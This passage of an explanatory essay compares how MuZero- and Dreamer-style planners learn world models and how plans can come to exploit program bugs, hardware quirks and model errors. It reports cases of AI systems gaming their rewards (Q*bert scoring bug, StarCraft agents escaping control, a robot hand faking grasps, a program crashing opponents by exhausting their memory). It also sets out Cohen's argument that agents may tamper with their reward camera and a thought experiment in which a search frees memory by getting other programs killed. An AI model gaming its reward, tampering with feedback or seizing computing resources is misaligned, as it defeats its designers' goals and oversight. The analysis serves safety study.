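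Switching to a search that tries every action in turn and ignores the policy's suggestions made performance collapse, even on the exact simulator. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to the value network, which seems to misjudge positions reached by moves the policy would rarely choose. AlphaZero probably has the same weakness, because its value network also learns from its own games.

By the end of training, the policy network has learned much of what the search found. So even if the search ranks moves by some confined quantity, that explains only part of how MuZero chooses its moves.

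### Dreamer's recurrent state

Dreamer doesn't search at all when it acts, because it does its planning beforehand by *training in imagination*, which means improving a policy on sequences that the learned model generates. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) describes the third version, DreamerV3.

DreamerV3's state has two parts. The recurrent state h is a running memory, and z is a discrete code for the current input. (Neither has anything to do with MuZero's function h or value target z.) At every step, the model updates the memory from the previous memory, code and action. An *encoder* then chooses the new code from the memory and the actual image x. A *dynamics predictor* tries to guess the code from the memory alone, without the image:

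hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

The sign ~ means that the program draws the code at random from the probabilities on the right. Three more networks take both h and z as input and predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image. The network that predicts the image is the *decoder*.

The loss has three parts. The prediction loss penalises errors in the image, the reward and the continuation flag. The dynamics loss penalises the dynamics predictor when its probabilities differ from the encoder's. The representation loss uses the same difference, at a tenth of the weight, to push the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict. The dynamics and representation losses give no training signal when the difference is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), which keeps the model from settling on codes that are trivial to predict because they contain no information.

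When the lights go out in the chess club's video, the encoder gives the code for a dark frame a probability of nearly 1. If the dynamics predictor had given that code a probability of 0.01, the difference would be about −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. If the memory had tracked the time and the predictor had given the code a probability of 0.9, the difference would be about 0.1 nats, which is below the floor. Training therefore favours a memory that tracks the time, even if no game in the club depends on the time, because the loss counts errors about the image as well as the reward.

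### Training in imagination

Two more networks use this model. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates the rewards to come. Each 16-step training sequence starts from a state that the model has computed from a recorded input, and uses no images after that. At each step, the actor picks an action, the dynamics predictor supplies the next code, and the other networks supply the reward and the continuation flag. The critic estimates the rewards that would come after the sequence ends.

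The program scores each imagined state with a *λ-return*, which it computes backwards from the end of the sequence, where the return equals the critic's value v:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁)

Here r is the predicted reward, c is the continuation flag, and γ is the discount of 0.997. The parameter λ sets how much weight the imagined sequence gets relative to the critic's value estimate.

Suppose a sequence has three states, λ is 0.9 and γ is 1. The critic's estimates for the states are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and the reward predictor outputs 0 points at the first state and 1 at the second. Then R₃ is 0.5, R₂ is 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.53, and R₁ is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 1.53, or about 1.48. R₁ exceeds the critic's estimate of 1.0 for the first state, so training makes the first action more likely. If the model had predicted that the episode ended at the second state, R₂ would be 1 and R₁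 would be exactly 1.0, so the return would not affect the action's probability. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor trying other actions.

Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, with a single set of settings. This was possible partly because DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), which turns a reward of 1 into 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 into 6.9. The best-known result came from the video game Minecraft, where collecting a diamond requires a long chain of tools and materials. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) reported in the earlier preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, that DreamerV3 found diamonds reliably without human demonstrations, and that none of the other algorithms they compared found one.

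### Dreamer 4

DreamerV3 learns its model while its agent plays the game. A robot learning this way could do damage while its policy is half-trained, which is one reason to learn from recordings alone. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, September 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that learns only from recordings.

The recordings are 2,541 hours of Minecraft, which contractors played for VPT, an earlier OpenAI project. They include the players' mouse and keyboard actions. Training has three phases:

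- The world model learns from the videos. A *tokenizer* with 400 million weights compresses each frame and learns by restoring frames after the program has hidden up to 90% of their patches. A dynamics network with 1.6 billion weights learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions, starting from random noise and refining it in four passes.
- The same network learns to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks. The researchers created these rewards from events in the recordings, such as obtaining a particular item.
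- The policy improves by reinforcement learning on sequences that the world model generates. The rest of the network stays frozen, apart from a new part that estimates values.

The dynamics network is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and it replaces the recurrent memory of DreamerV3. Its input is the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play.

Two design choices keep the task from distorting the model's predictions about the game. The parts of the network that receive the task get input from the rest of the network but send none back, so the predicted future depends on the agent's actions and not directly on its current task. The researchers also trained the dynamics on clips drawn evenly from the recordings, although half the data for the policy and the rewards came from clips in which a player completes a task. If the dynamics had been trained on that same mix,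 the model might have predicted success too often. In imagination training, a penalty keeps the policy close to the way the human players acted. The penalty probably also keeps the agent in situations covered by the model's training data, as He and colleagues found MuZero's policy network does.

The tests consisted of 1,000 one-hour episodes in the real game, each in a new random world. A fixed sequence of task prompts led the agent through the intermediate items. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, on average to get one. An agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 model and learned to imitate the players made the iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. VPT's own agent, trained on about a hundred times as much video, made sticks in 53% of episodes and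 rarely got further. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds after learning only from recordings.

In a separate experiment, people instead of the agent played inside Dreamer 4's world model and tried to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model, a large version of Oasis. After a player placed a few blocks, Oasis often added whole structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4 made smaller mistakes, sometimes showing inventory items that were unclear or changed over time.

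The model needed few recordings of actions. When the researchers gave it all the video but the actions for only 100 hours of it, one measure of its prediction accuracy reached 85% of the level it had with all the actions, and another reached 100%. Hafner and colleagues suggest that later models could learn from ordinary web videos, which have no action records but show far more of the world than any game. They have already trained a model on video of real robots.

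Some 2026 work still builds on the older recurrent design. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) experiments with DreamerV3 and two variants that replace its recurrent network. *Self-supervised Hierarchical Visual Reasoning with World Model* (2026) stacks several levels of memory and code and still trains on reconstruction and imagined sequences. *DreamTest* (2026) uses the recurrent model to predict from a starting configuration whether a trained agent will fail. None of these is a direct successor to Dreamer 4.

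### What each loss keeps

MuZero's loss favors keeping information only when it helps predict rewards, values or the search's choices. Dreamer's loss also favors keeping anything that helps reconstruct the image. *MuDreamer* (2024), which trains a similar agent without reconstruction, describes Dreamer's approach as forcing all information about the observations through the model's hidden state.

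In the club video, information about the lights is useful to MuZero's hidden state only if the lights affect the result or how MuZero plays. It is always useful to Dreamer's, because the lights change most of the pixels. Similarly, a Dreamer-style model trained on footage of people unplugging the computer would benefit from representing the operator's hand, the plug and the dark screen afterwards. MuZero's model would need them only if unplugging led to lost points in the recorded games.

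These are tendencies of the training and don't guarantee what the states contain. MuZero's loss doesn't discourage keeping useless information, except through its general penalty on large weights. Dreamer can also lose information, because its representation loss favours codes that are easy to predict. Hafner and colleagues gave this loss a low weight to avoid erasing fine details, though too low a weight keeps details that don't matter for control.

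The additional information helps when rewards are rare. If an agent has never scored a point, a MuZero-style network can satisfy the reward and value terms perfectly by predicting 0 everywhere, so only the policy term trains the hidden state to distinguish one room from another. A decoder would still learn from the images. MuZero scored 0 at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where points are rare, while the human testers averaged 4,753. That fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because such games are hard for most learning systems.

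Few experiments compare the two losses directly. Hamrick et al. trained a version of MuZero that also had to reconstruct its observations. Its model was slightly more accurate, but the pattern of their results stayed the same. He et al. suspect that a reconstruction loss would help a model generalise when data are scarce, but they left testing this for later work.

### A predicted score

Dreamer's model may represent the lights in its state, but the actor's objective is still to maximise the predicted chess score. The actor and the critic both take the whole state as input, so they can use this information. If games in the recordings tended to go badly after dark, the predicted score would depend on the lights too.

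In both systems, the planner judges its options by a network's predictions. MuZero's search adds predicted rewards to a predicted value, or uses the value alone in board games. DreamerV3's actor learns from predicted rewards, predictions of whether the episode will continue, and the critic's value estimates. These networks learn earlier, with the true score as their target. DreamerV3's critic also trains on rewards from recorded sequences, at a lower weight, but its actor trains only on imagined sequences. When AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a game, it replaces its predicted value with the engine's result. MuZero's search and Dreamer's imagined sequences still rely on predictions at that point.

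Hafner and colleagues noticed that a reward predictor with random initial weights can predict large rewards that don't exist, which delays learning. They now start its output weights at zero so that it initially predicts no reward. Later in training, the predictor can still be wrong about situations missing from its training data, and a policy may learn to exploit the error.

A planner that learns its model can still be confined. MuZero's choice of move depends on its observations, the legal moves at the root, the weights, the number of simulations and the random seed. When the observations are chess positions encoded by a program, as in the experiments of Schrittwieser and colleagues, the search passes the confinement test for the same reason as AlphaZero's. If the observations come from a camera over the table, two frames can show the same position under different lighting, and the network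 may value them differently. If the task state means the position on the board, the ranking of moves can then change with something outside the task state, such as the lighting. Whether it does depends on what the network learned in training.

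## How quirks of the implementation get into a learned model and its plans

A learned world model can pick up other unplanned things from its recordings besides the lights in the chess club. Footage of a video game shows how the program behaved on the computer that ran it, including bugs and delays. The model can learn to predict these, and a planner can then use them. The model may also predict things that never happen.

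### Program quirks, hardware facts and model errors

A *program quirk* is real but unintended behaviour of the game or task program, such as a scoring bug. A *hardware fact* is a property of the host machine (the computer the system runs on) or of other physical equipment, such as free memory, processor speed or wear in a sensor. A *model error* is behaviour that exists in the learned model but not in the environment that supplied its training data.

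Replaying a suspicious plan helps to tell whether its value comes from a model error, a quirk of the program, or a quirk of the hardware. Suppose a planner finds a series of button presses that its model values at 100 points, far more than ordinary play earns. If the real game awards nothing on repeated tries, the 100 points were a model error. If the game does award the points, someone can run the same program on a different computer. A program quirk should still produce the points there, but points that depended on the first computer's slow processor may disappear. Some cases are mixed, because a bug may occur only under certain hardware conditions.

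Training on more data also tends to remove model errors, while making the model more accurate about bugs and equipment. When an agent tries to use a model error in the real environment, it fails, and the failure becomes a training example that contradicts the error. When it uses a scoring bug, it receives the points, and the next version of the model predicts them with more confidence. The loss only compares predictions with records, so the model learns a bug the same way it learns an intended rule.

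### When a hardware fact can enter a plan

A planner has reason to bring about a hardware condition only if that condition affects both the observations and the reward, and the planner's actions can change it.

If the temperature of a computer's processor changes neither the pictures nor the score of a game, training doesn't push the model to represent it. If an icon in the corner of the screen shows the temperature, training does push Dreamer's model to track it, as with the club's lights, but still doesn't push the ranking of actions to depend on it. If heat also slows down the enemies in the game, a planner can score more by playing differently on a hot machine. But planning to heat the processor can't help unless some action in the game does that, for instance by filling the screen with explosions.

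The evidence of a quirk in the training data can be indirect. In Atari games, MuZero's network receives its recent actions as well as the screens. If explosions make the next wave of enemies easier, it can learn that explosions lead to higher scores even if no icon on the screen shows the effect, and perhaps without any number in its hidden state that corresponds to temperature. But if none of the training games included many explosions, the model's prediction of their effect is a guess.

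### The lagging display

A small example shows why it matters what the model keeps in its state. In one game, normal play earns 10 points. A certain button sequence earns 100 points when it triggers a glitch and nothing when it doesn't. The recordings contain 200 attempts at the sequence, 100 made while the display was lagging and 100 while it wasn't. The glitch occurred in 30 of the attempts with lag and in none of those without it. A player can also make the display lag on purpose, but loses 5 points for doing so.

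Three planners choose between the honest line, the glitch, and causing the lag and then trying the glitch. The first uses a rules engine that a programmer wrote from the game's manual. The second uses a learned model whose state leaves out the lag, so it can only average over all 200 attempts. The third uses a learned model that tracks the lag.

| Planner's model | Honest line | Glitch now | Cause lag, then glitch | Choice |
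|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules engine | 10 | 0 | −5 | Honest line |
| Learned, without lag | 10 | 15 | 10 | Glitch, always |
| Learned, with lag | 10 | 0, or 30 if the display already lags | 25 | Cause lag, unless it is already there |

The model without lag gives an expected value of 15 points (30/200 × 100). The model with lag gives 30 points (30/100 × 100) when the display lags, and 25 (30 − 5) when the planner has to cause the lag itself. The 30 is estimated from 100 attempts, so it has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Even if the true value were 21, causing the lag would yield 16 points and still beat the honest line.

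The planner without lag in its model can do badly if the display lags less often during play than it did in the recordings. Its estimate of 15 points for the glitch is right only if the display lags half the time, as it did there. If the display lags a tenth of the time, the glitch earns 3 points on average, but the planner still chooses it over the honest line's 10 points on every turn. The two earn the same when the display lags a third of the time.

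The planner with the rules engine passes the confinement test. The learned model without lag also passes, because it ranks the glitch first whether or not the display is lagging. The display influenced that ranking earlier, through the weights, which the test holds fixed. The model with lag fails because its ranking changes with the state of the display. Its planner also pushes the display towards lag. This is a small version of what Omohundro expected of his chess robot, though the planner's only objective is still game points.

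A learned model could also be wrong about what causes a hardware quirk. Suppose the hardware makes the display lag in crowded scenes, and players tend to open menus in those scenes. A model trained on their games may predict that opening a menu causes the lag, and the planner would then give up 5 points to open a menu that has no effect on it.

### A scoring bug in Q*bert

The best-known program quirk in this literature was found by a method that has no learned world model and never predicts what an action will lead to. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used an *evolution strategy*, a method from the 1970s, to train networks to play eight Atari games. The program makes 798 copies of a network with 1.7 million weights, adds random noise to each copy, and has each one play. It then moves the weights towards a weighted average of the 50 best-scoring copies and repeats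 the process.

In Q*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of platforms, one network finished the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms started to blink, the game did not move on to the next level, and the score rose to nearly a million within the time limit. The researchers could not explain why. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions. Its average was about 263,000, and the spread was larger than the average. The other two training runs with the same method averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points.

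Another Q*bert network's behavior shows how hard it can be to tell a bug from a rule. The network lured an enemy to the edge and jumped off, and the enemy followed. It lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat the trick indefinitely. All of this follows the game's code, though presumably no designer intended it.

The bug is in the game program, so a learned model trained on games that triggered it would probably learn to predict it. Whether such games turn up is a matter of chance. If they do, the reward and value terms in MuZero's loss would push its network to represent whatever precedes the blinking, because nothing else in the game predicts so many points. A rules engine written from the manual would not include the bug, though hand-written engines can have bugs of their own.

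*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 firsthand accounts of such surprises. One comes from a benchmark in which teams of agents fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The rewards rose during training, and the researchers thought it was going well. When they looked at the games, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area where the benchmark's software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought competently for them. The bug was in how the benchmark's code connected to the game's.

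### Equipment in the data

The clearest example in that collection of a search exploiting its hardware also involves no learned model. In work published in 2002, Bird and Layzell ran an evolutionary search on real circuits, using a board of programmable switches and transistors. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, at 25,000 cycles a second, and deliberately left out the capacitors that normally set the frequency. One circuit got a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio receiver, using tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The scoring function sampled only two milliseconds at a time, and the signals looked stable enough over that window. Dharna and colleagues point out that a simplified simulation of the circuit would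 have contained no radio waves for the search to exploit.

A learned model can absorb the characteristics of physical equipment just as directly. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) ran a version of Dreamer on four physical robots without a simulator. One was a four-legged robot with twelve motors, whose model learned from the motors' angles and the body's orientation and rotation. It started on its back and learned to roll over, stand and walk in an hour. When the researchers then pushed it with a pole, it learned within ten minutes to withstand light pushes or get back on its feet. A model trained this way can't separate the laws of motion from the condition of the robot's particular motors, and it doesn't need to for walking. Wu and colleagues see learning on the physical robot as an advantage, because behaviour learned in a simulator inherits the simulator's inaccuracies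 and doesn't adapt when the world changes.

As with AlphaZero, the computer's speed can affect the weights. In *DayDreamer*, one process moves the robot while another trains the networks as fast as it can, so a faster computer does more training per minute of walking.

Their second robot, an arm that moves balls between two bins, shows how a hardware quirk could enter a plan. The arm earns 1 point for grasping a ball, and the program detects a grasp when the gripper closes only partway. An empty gripper that jammed halfway would give the same reading. If the arm could cause jams, say by scraping the gripper against the edge of the bin, they would meet all the conditions for entering a plan, because they would show up in the gripper readings, trigger a reward and respond to the arm's actions. This example is hypothetical, and Wu and colleagues describe no such exploit by the walking robot,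 whose reward also comes from its own sensors.

None of these cases shows a planner like MuZero or Dreamer exploiting the computer it runs on. The radio circuit had no model, and the robots, which had one, did what their designers intended. The usual test beds give such a planner little opportunity to exploit its computer. An Atari emulator that waits for each action produces the same frames on a slow computer as on a fast one, so the recordings contain no information about the computer's speed. A robot's recordings can reflect that speed because its motors keep moving while the computer calculates.

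### Playing against the model's mistakes

In one well-documented case, by contrast, an agent exploited errors in its own learned model. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent on a task in the shooting game Doom. Monsters at the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player has to stay alive for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps (about a minute). They recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 weights entirely inside these predictions.

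In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters inside the model from firing at all during some games. When a fireball did start to form, the controller moved so that it went out. These movements have no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point to two causes. The controller reached situations far from the random play in the recordings, where the model was wrong. It also received the prediction network's whole internal memory as input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory instead of just the screen. DreamerV3's actor has the same kind of access to its model.

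They reduced the problem by making the model more random. A *temperature* setting controls how widely the program samples from the model's predictions for the next frame. They trained a controller at each of several temperatures and compared its average survival time inside the model with its average over 100 real games.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
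|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random survives about 210 steps in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the player did, so the controller could survive without a trick. Raising the temperature adds noise, which makes tricks unreliable because a movement that puts out a fireball in one sample can fail in the next. Too much noise made the model too hard to learn from, so the best temperature was an intermediate one, which had to be found by testing in the real game.

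Even without access to the model's memory, a planner that picks the highest of many predictions tends to favour overestimates. Suppose an honest plan is worth 10 points and the model values it correctly. Twenty other plans are each worth 5, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. There is about a 97% chance that at least one of the twenty is estimated above 10, and the highest estimate among them averages about 14. The planner will therefore almost always reject the honest plan for one worth half as much. A longer search makes this worse because it compares more plans. This fits the drop in MuZero's scores that Hamrick and colleagues measured when they gave it more simulations.

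Recent work measures how such errors add up. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate errors about what happens next from errors about reward. Let J be the total discounted reward of a policy, either in the real environment M or in the learned one M̂. The largest error of the reward model in any situation is ε_rew, and the largest error of the dynamics model is ε_dyn. Then

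|J(M) − J(M̂)| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))] · ε_dyn

Here γ is the discount, and L_f, L_r and L_π limit how strongly the next state, the reward and the policy's action can react to a small change in their inputs. The formula holds only when γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1. With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and L_f = L_π = 0.5, a reward error of 0.1 can shift the total by at most 1 point, and a dynamics error of 0.1 by at most about 4.2. If L_f rises to 0.7, the limit for the dynamics error rises to nearly 25, because each step now magnifies the errors of the steps before it.

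Timor and colleagues checked the formula on 525 small test problems, and it held in all of them. In the median case, though, the limit was about 65 times the actual gap, so it is more useful for identifying which errors matter than for predicting the size of the gap. All the test problems had deterministic dynamics. The formula also uses the largest error anywhere, which is large in a case like Doom because the model has had little training data from the situations that the policy steers toward.

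Their result on reward errors applies directly to the lagging display. Random errors that average to zero do little harm, because a program can generate more imagined sequences and the errors cancel. A systematic bias remains however many sequences it generates. If the display never lags during play, the glitch is worth 0 points, but the model without lag would still value it at 15 after a million imagined attempts.

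Dreamer 4 (2025) generates video frame by frame, so a flaw in one frame becomes part of the input for the next, and errors can build up over a long imagined sequence. Hafner and colleagues found that training a network to predict the direction from noise to the finished frame, as is common for video generators, produces small errors that accumulate, so they trained theirs to predict the finished frame itself. During generation, the program also adds slight noise to the past frames, which makes the model less sensitive to flaws in its own output.

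The rule for improving Dreamer 4's policy depends on whether an imagined outcome was better or worse than expected, but not by how much. Hafner and colleagues chose this rule so that tasks with large rewards wouldn't crowd out the others. An imagined gain of 1,000 points should also change the policy no more than a gain of 1, though even a false gain of 1 still changes it in the wrong direction.

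Other designs prevent the policy's training from changing the model. In the robot version of Dreamer, the signals that train the actor and critic don't change the world model's weights. Wu and colleagues explain that otherwise the model's predictions would become too optimistic, because it would learn to predict success instead of what happens.

### The task or the signal that reports it

Model errors disappear when an agent keeps checking its model against reality, but a learned model that is accurate about everything the agent has observed can still leave open what the reward depends on. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from observations such as rewards. They argue that the agent can never separate the message from what the message is about. If people send a high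 reward when something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that they wanted the reward itself to be sent, and no observation can refute this. It then has an incentive to interfere with how the reward reaches it.

In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, Cohen describes an imaginary magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives it as its reward. In all the agent's experience, the number on the box has matched the number in the camera's picture. The data therefore fit equally well with the reward following the number on the box or following whatever number the camera sees. More data of the same kind doesn't distinguish these two explanations, because both predict all of it correctly.

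The two accounts predict different rewards for a plan such as holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose useful work brings the number on the box to 0.6, and the number drops to 0.5 if the agent spends its time holding the card. If the agent gives the camera account probability *p*, it expects a reward of (1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × 1 from holding the card, which exceeds 0.6 when *p* is above 0.2. An agent with *p* = 0.1 would keep working if only the next reward counted. If it has 100 steps ahead of it, trying the card once lowers its expected reward on that step by 0.05, but gives it a one-in-ten chance of an extra 0.4 on each of the other 99 steps, or about 4 in expectation. A far-sighted agent would try the card, and the camera would read a 1.

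This explains why one of the remedies Cohen and colleagues discuss is *myopia*, which means building agents that consider only the next reward or so. They also discuss imitating people, avoiding risk, and inferring goals from people's behaviour, and they have concerns about each.

The argument depends on the agent having to learn where reward comes from. In the interview, Cohen therefore excludes chess and Go programs. AlphaZero has the code for the effects of its moves, so its search doesn't need to receive the result from the board. He would rather call its method optimal control than reinforcement learning. He adds that nobody can supply such code for the real world or for most of the economically useful tasks he can think of.

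It also needs an action that can make the signal stop matching the task. *REALab* (2020), a study of how agents might tamper with their feedback, notes that standard formulations of reinforcement learning rule this out by assuming that the agent can't influence the feedback. The assumption is nearly true for MuZero playing Atari, since joystick commands affect the score only through the game. It fails for the arm with the bins, whose reward sensor is in its gripper.

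MuZero and Dreamer differ from the idealised agent in other ways that weaken the argument. Each has one set of weights rather than a list of explanations with probabilities, and neither plans experiments to decide between explanations. In a case unlike any in training, such as the card, the explanation that the reward predictor's output matches depends on how the network happens to generalise. MuZero's search also mostly stays close to familiar play, so it may never evaluate a plan that involves the card. However, both systems rank actions by predicted reward or value by design. Turner's objection, that training with reward doesn't make reward the goal, is therefore weaker against their planning than against a network trained without planning.

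There is some evidence that a system can do well on its training signal without doing the task, even when it has no planner. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, people watched video clips of a robot hand and judged in which clip the hand came closer to grasping an object. Their judgements were used to train the reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it had a grip. Adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge fixed the problem. The training process had exploited the camera's position, a feature of the hardware, without any model of cameras.

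Adding a second source of information helps for the same reason. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that without simplifying assumptions no agent can avoid being misled by a faulty reward signal. Treating the reward as evidence about the goal instead of as the goal doesn't solve this, because the agent still doesn't know how the evidence relates to the truth. An agent does better when it can check one source of reward information against another. Under certain assumptions, so does a *quantiliser*, which picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best, though Cohen and colleagues count quantilisers among the approaches that concern them. For the arm with the bins, a cross-check could be a camera looking into the gripper. If the gripper reported a grasp and the camera showed no ball, the recordings would contain a case in which the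 two accounts of the reward disagree. The check would work as long as the arm couldn't also block the camera.

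## How memory, time and the host machine can affect a search over programmed rules

The argument that AlphaZero's search passes the confinement test rested on the assumptions that the search runs on a single thread (one sequence of instructions) for a fixed number of simulations, that its arithmetic always gives the same results, and that the computer has enough memory for the search tree. A real chess program has limited memory, often plays against a clock, and usually divides its work among many threads that run at the same time. Each of these can let a fact about the host machine change which move the program chooses. Whether the program has any reason to change the machine is a separate question.

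### Counted simulations and timed matches

During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess, 80 in shogi and 200 in Go, according to Silver and colleagues. If another program had slowed the computer until a chess search took 80 milliseconds, the search would still have stopped after 800 simulations. The only effect would have been that finished games reached the learner later.

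The 2017 matches allowed one minute per move. The 2018 match allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds for each move, according to DeepMind (2018). Silver and colleagues report a speed of 60,000 positions a second for 2018, so the 15 seconds alone were enough to search 900,000 positions, over a thousand times the training budget. When a program also divides its own time over a game, a slow stretch early on can leave less time for later moves.

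Silver and colleagues tested the effect of time by reducing AlphaZero's thinking time but not its opponents'. AlphaZero still won its chess match against Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's time. In shogi, it won 46% of its games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's time, about half its score at full time. Machine speed therefore affects play, though it takes a large change to show up in the results.

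### Threads that finish in a different order

The chips that run neural networks are most efficient on batches of positions, so programs like AlphaZero usually run several simulations at once. While a thread waits for the network's value, the program commonly records a temporary loss, called a *virtual loss*, for the path that thread chose. This steers other threads towards other moves. The real value later replaces the virtual loss.

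Suppose a search has made 16 visits, the exploration constant is 1.25, and moves A and B each have a prior of 0.5. A has 9 visits and an average value of 0.20, and B has 7 visits and an average value of 0.10. AlphaZero's selection rule gives A a score of 0.45 and B a score of 0.41. The first thread therefore takes A and reaches a position that the network will value at 0.60.

If that value arrives before the second thread chooses, A's average rises to 0.24 and its score to 0.47, against 0.42 for B, so the second thread also takes A. If it arrives just after, the virtual loss still counts against A when the second thread chooses. A's average is then 0.08 and its score 0.31, so the second thread takes B.

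A timing difference of a few microseconds determines which of these happens, and it can depend on the processor's temperature or on whatever else the computer is doing. Even with the same position, weights, simulation count and seed, a search with several threads can therefore fail the confinement test, strictly applied. The final choice should stay the same in most positions, because one move has far more visits than the others, but it can change when the decision is close. This may explain the small departures from determinism that Tomašev and colleagues allowed for.

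A programmer can remove the effect by using one thread or by making the threads report in a fixed order, though either makes the search somewhat slower. Leaving it in mostly adds noise. The network can't predict from the board which thread will finish first, so it has little to learn from the effect during training.

### When the tree outgrows the memory

Suppose a program stores 16 bytes for each legal move and a typical position has 35 of them. The tree from an 800-simulation search then takes about 450 kilobytes. At 80,000 positions a second, the tree would reach about 2.7 gigabytes in a minute and 160 gigabytes in an hour. The programmer has to decide whether the search should stop adding positions or discard old ones when memory runs out, because otherwise it may crash.

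Conventional engines also depend on memory. Stockfish keeps a table of positions it has examined so that it can reuse their values when a different order of moves reaches the same position. In the 2017 match it had 64 threads but only one gigabyte for this table, which critics said held it back. McGourty (2018) reported in *AlphaZero really is that good* that Stockfish ran in a powerful configuration and managed its own time in the 2018 match, which AlphaZero still won. The size of the table presumably affected some of Stockfish's moves in both matches, but only the people running the match could change it, because the moves themselves had no effect on how much memory Stockfish had.

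### The tic-tac-toe memory bomb

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes a student competition in which one program's moves affected another program's memory. The competition took place in a 1997 graduate class that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin. The students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Most submitted ordinary search programs, but one submitted a neural network produced by an evolutionary process. The network took the board as input and output the coordinates of its move.

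The output units used an exponential function, which let the network choose squares very far away. The evolved network won many games by opening with such a move. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

The trick depended on how the opponents had written their programs. A program that stores every square of a board 10,000 squares on a side needs 100 million cells, or 100 megabytes at one byte each, which was more than a typical PC had in 1997. A program that implemented the same rules but stored only a list of occupied squares would have added one entry and kept playing.

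With its weights fixed, the network probably passes the confinement test, since it maps boards to moves and reads nothing else. It had no representation of memory, but the evolutionary process responded to memory because crashes counted as wins and wins decided which networks survived. The network would presumably have kept making its distant move even against opponents that stored boards efficiently, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would look for another way to disable them.

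GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, got around a limit on computing time in a similar way. Researchers had limited how much processor time a candidate program could use, to stop runaway computation. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

### A search that frees memory by accident

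Neither of those systems searched a tree of moves. In an online discussion of Omohundro's chess robot, one participant pointed out that even superhuman chess and Go programs had never been seen shutting down other programs to get more computing power. Another replied that an evolutionary algorithm might learn to do this but a tree search never would. The essayist Gwern Branwen answered with a thought experiment, based on the memory bomb, in which something like AlphaZero does learn it:

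1. The programmer forgets to limit the tree's memory, sets a limit that is wrong for the machine, or limits the tree's depth and not its total number of positions.
2. The search examines many alternatives at each level, and the tree fills the computer's memory.
3. The operating system responds by shutting down a program. In Linux, the component that does this is the *OOM killer* (for "out of memory"), and it may choose a program other than the one that caused the shortage. Gwern says this has happened to him.
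4. The search takes over the freed memory and examines more positions.
5. Its evaluations become more accurate, and it wins more often.
6. Training reinforces what led to the wins. The network influences whether the search goes wide or deep, so it learns to go wide early in the game, until the operating system shuts something down, and then to go deep.

The network receives no information about memory. Gwern suggests it could use the complexity of a position as a clue to memory use, since certain positions tend to come up once the tree has reached a certain size. The system never represents another program or acts on one directly.

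Gwern cautions that AlphaZero's network might be unable to detect the benefit, which could look like noise in the value estimates, depending on how the program expands its tree. He thinks the story better fits variants in which the network controls the expansion directly.

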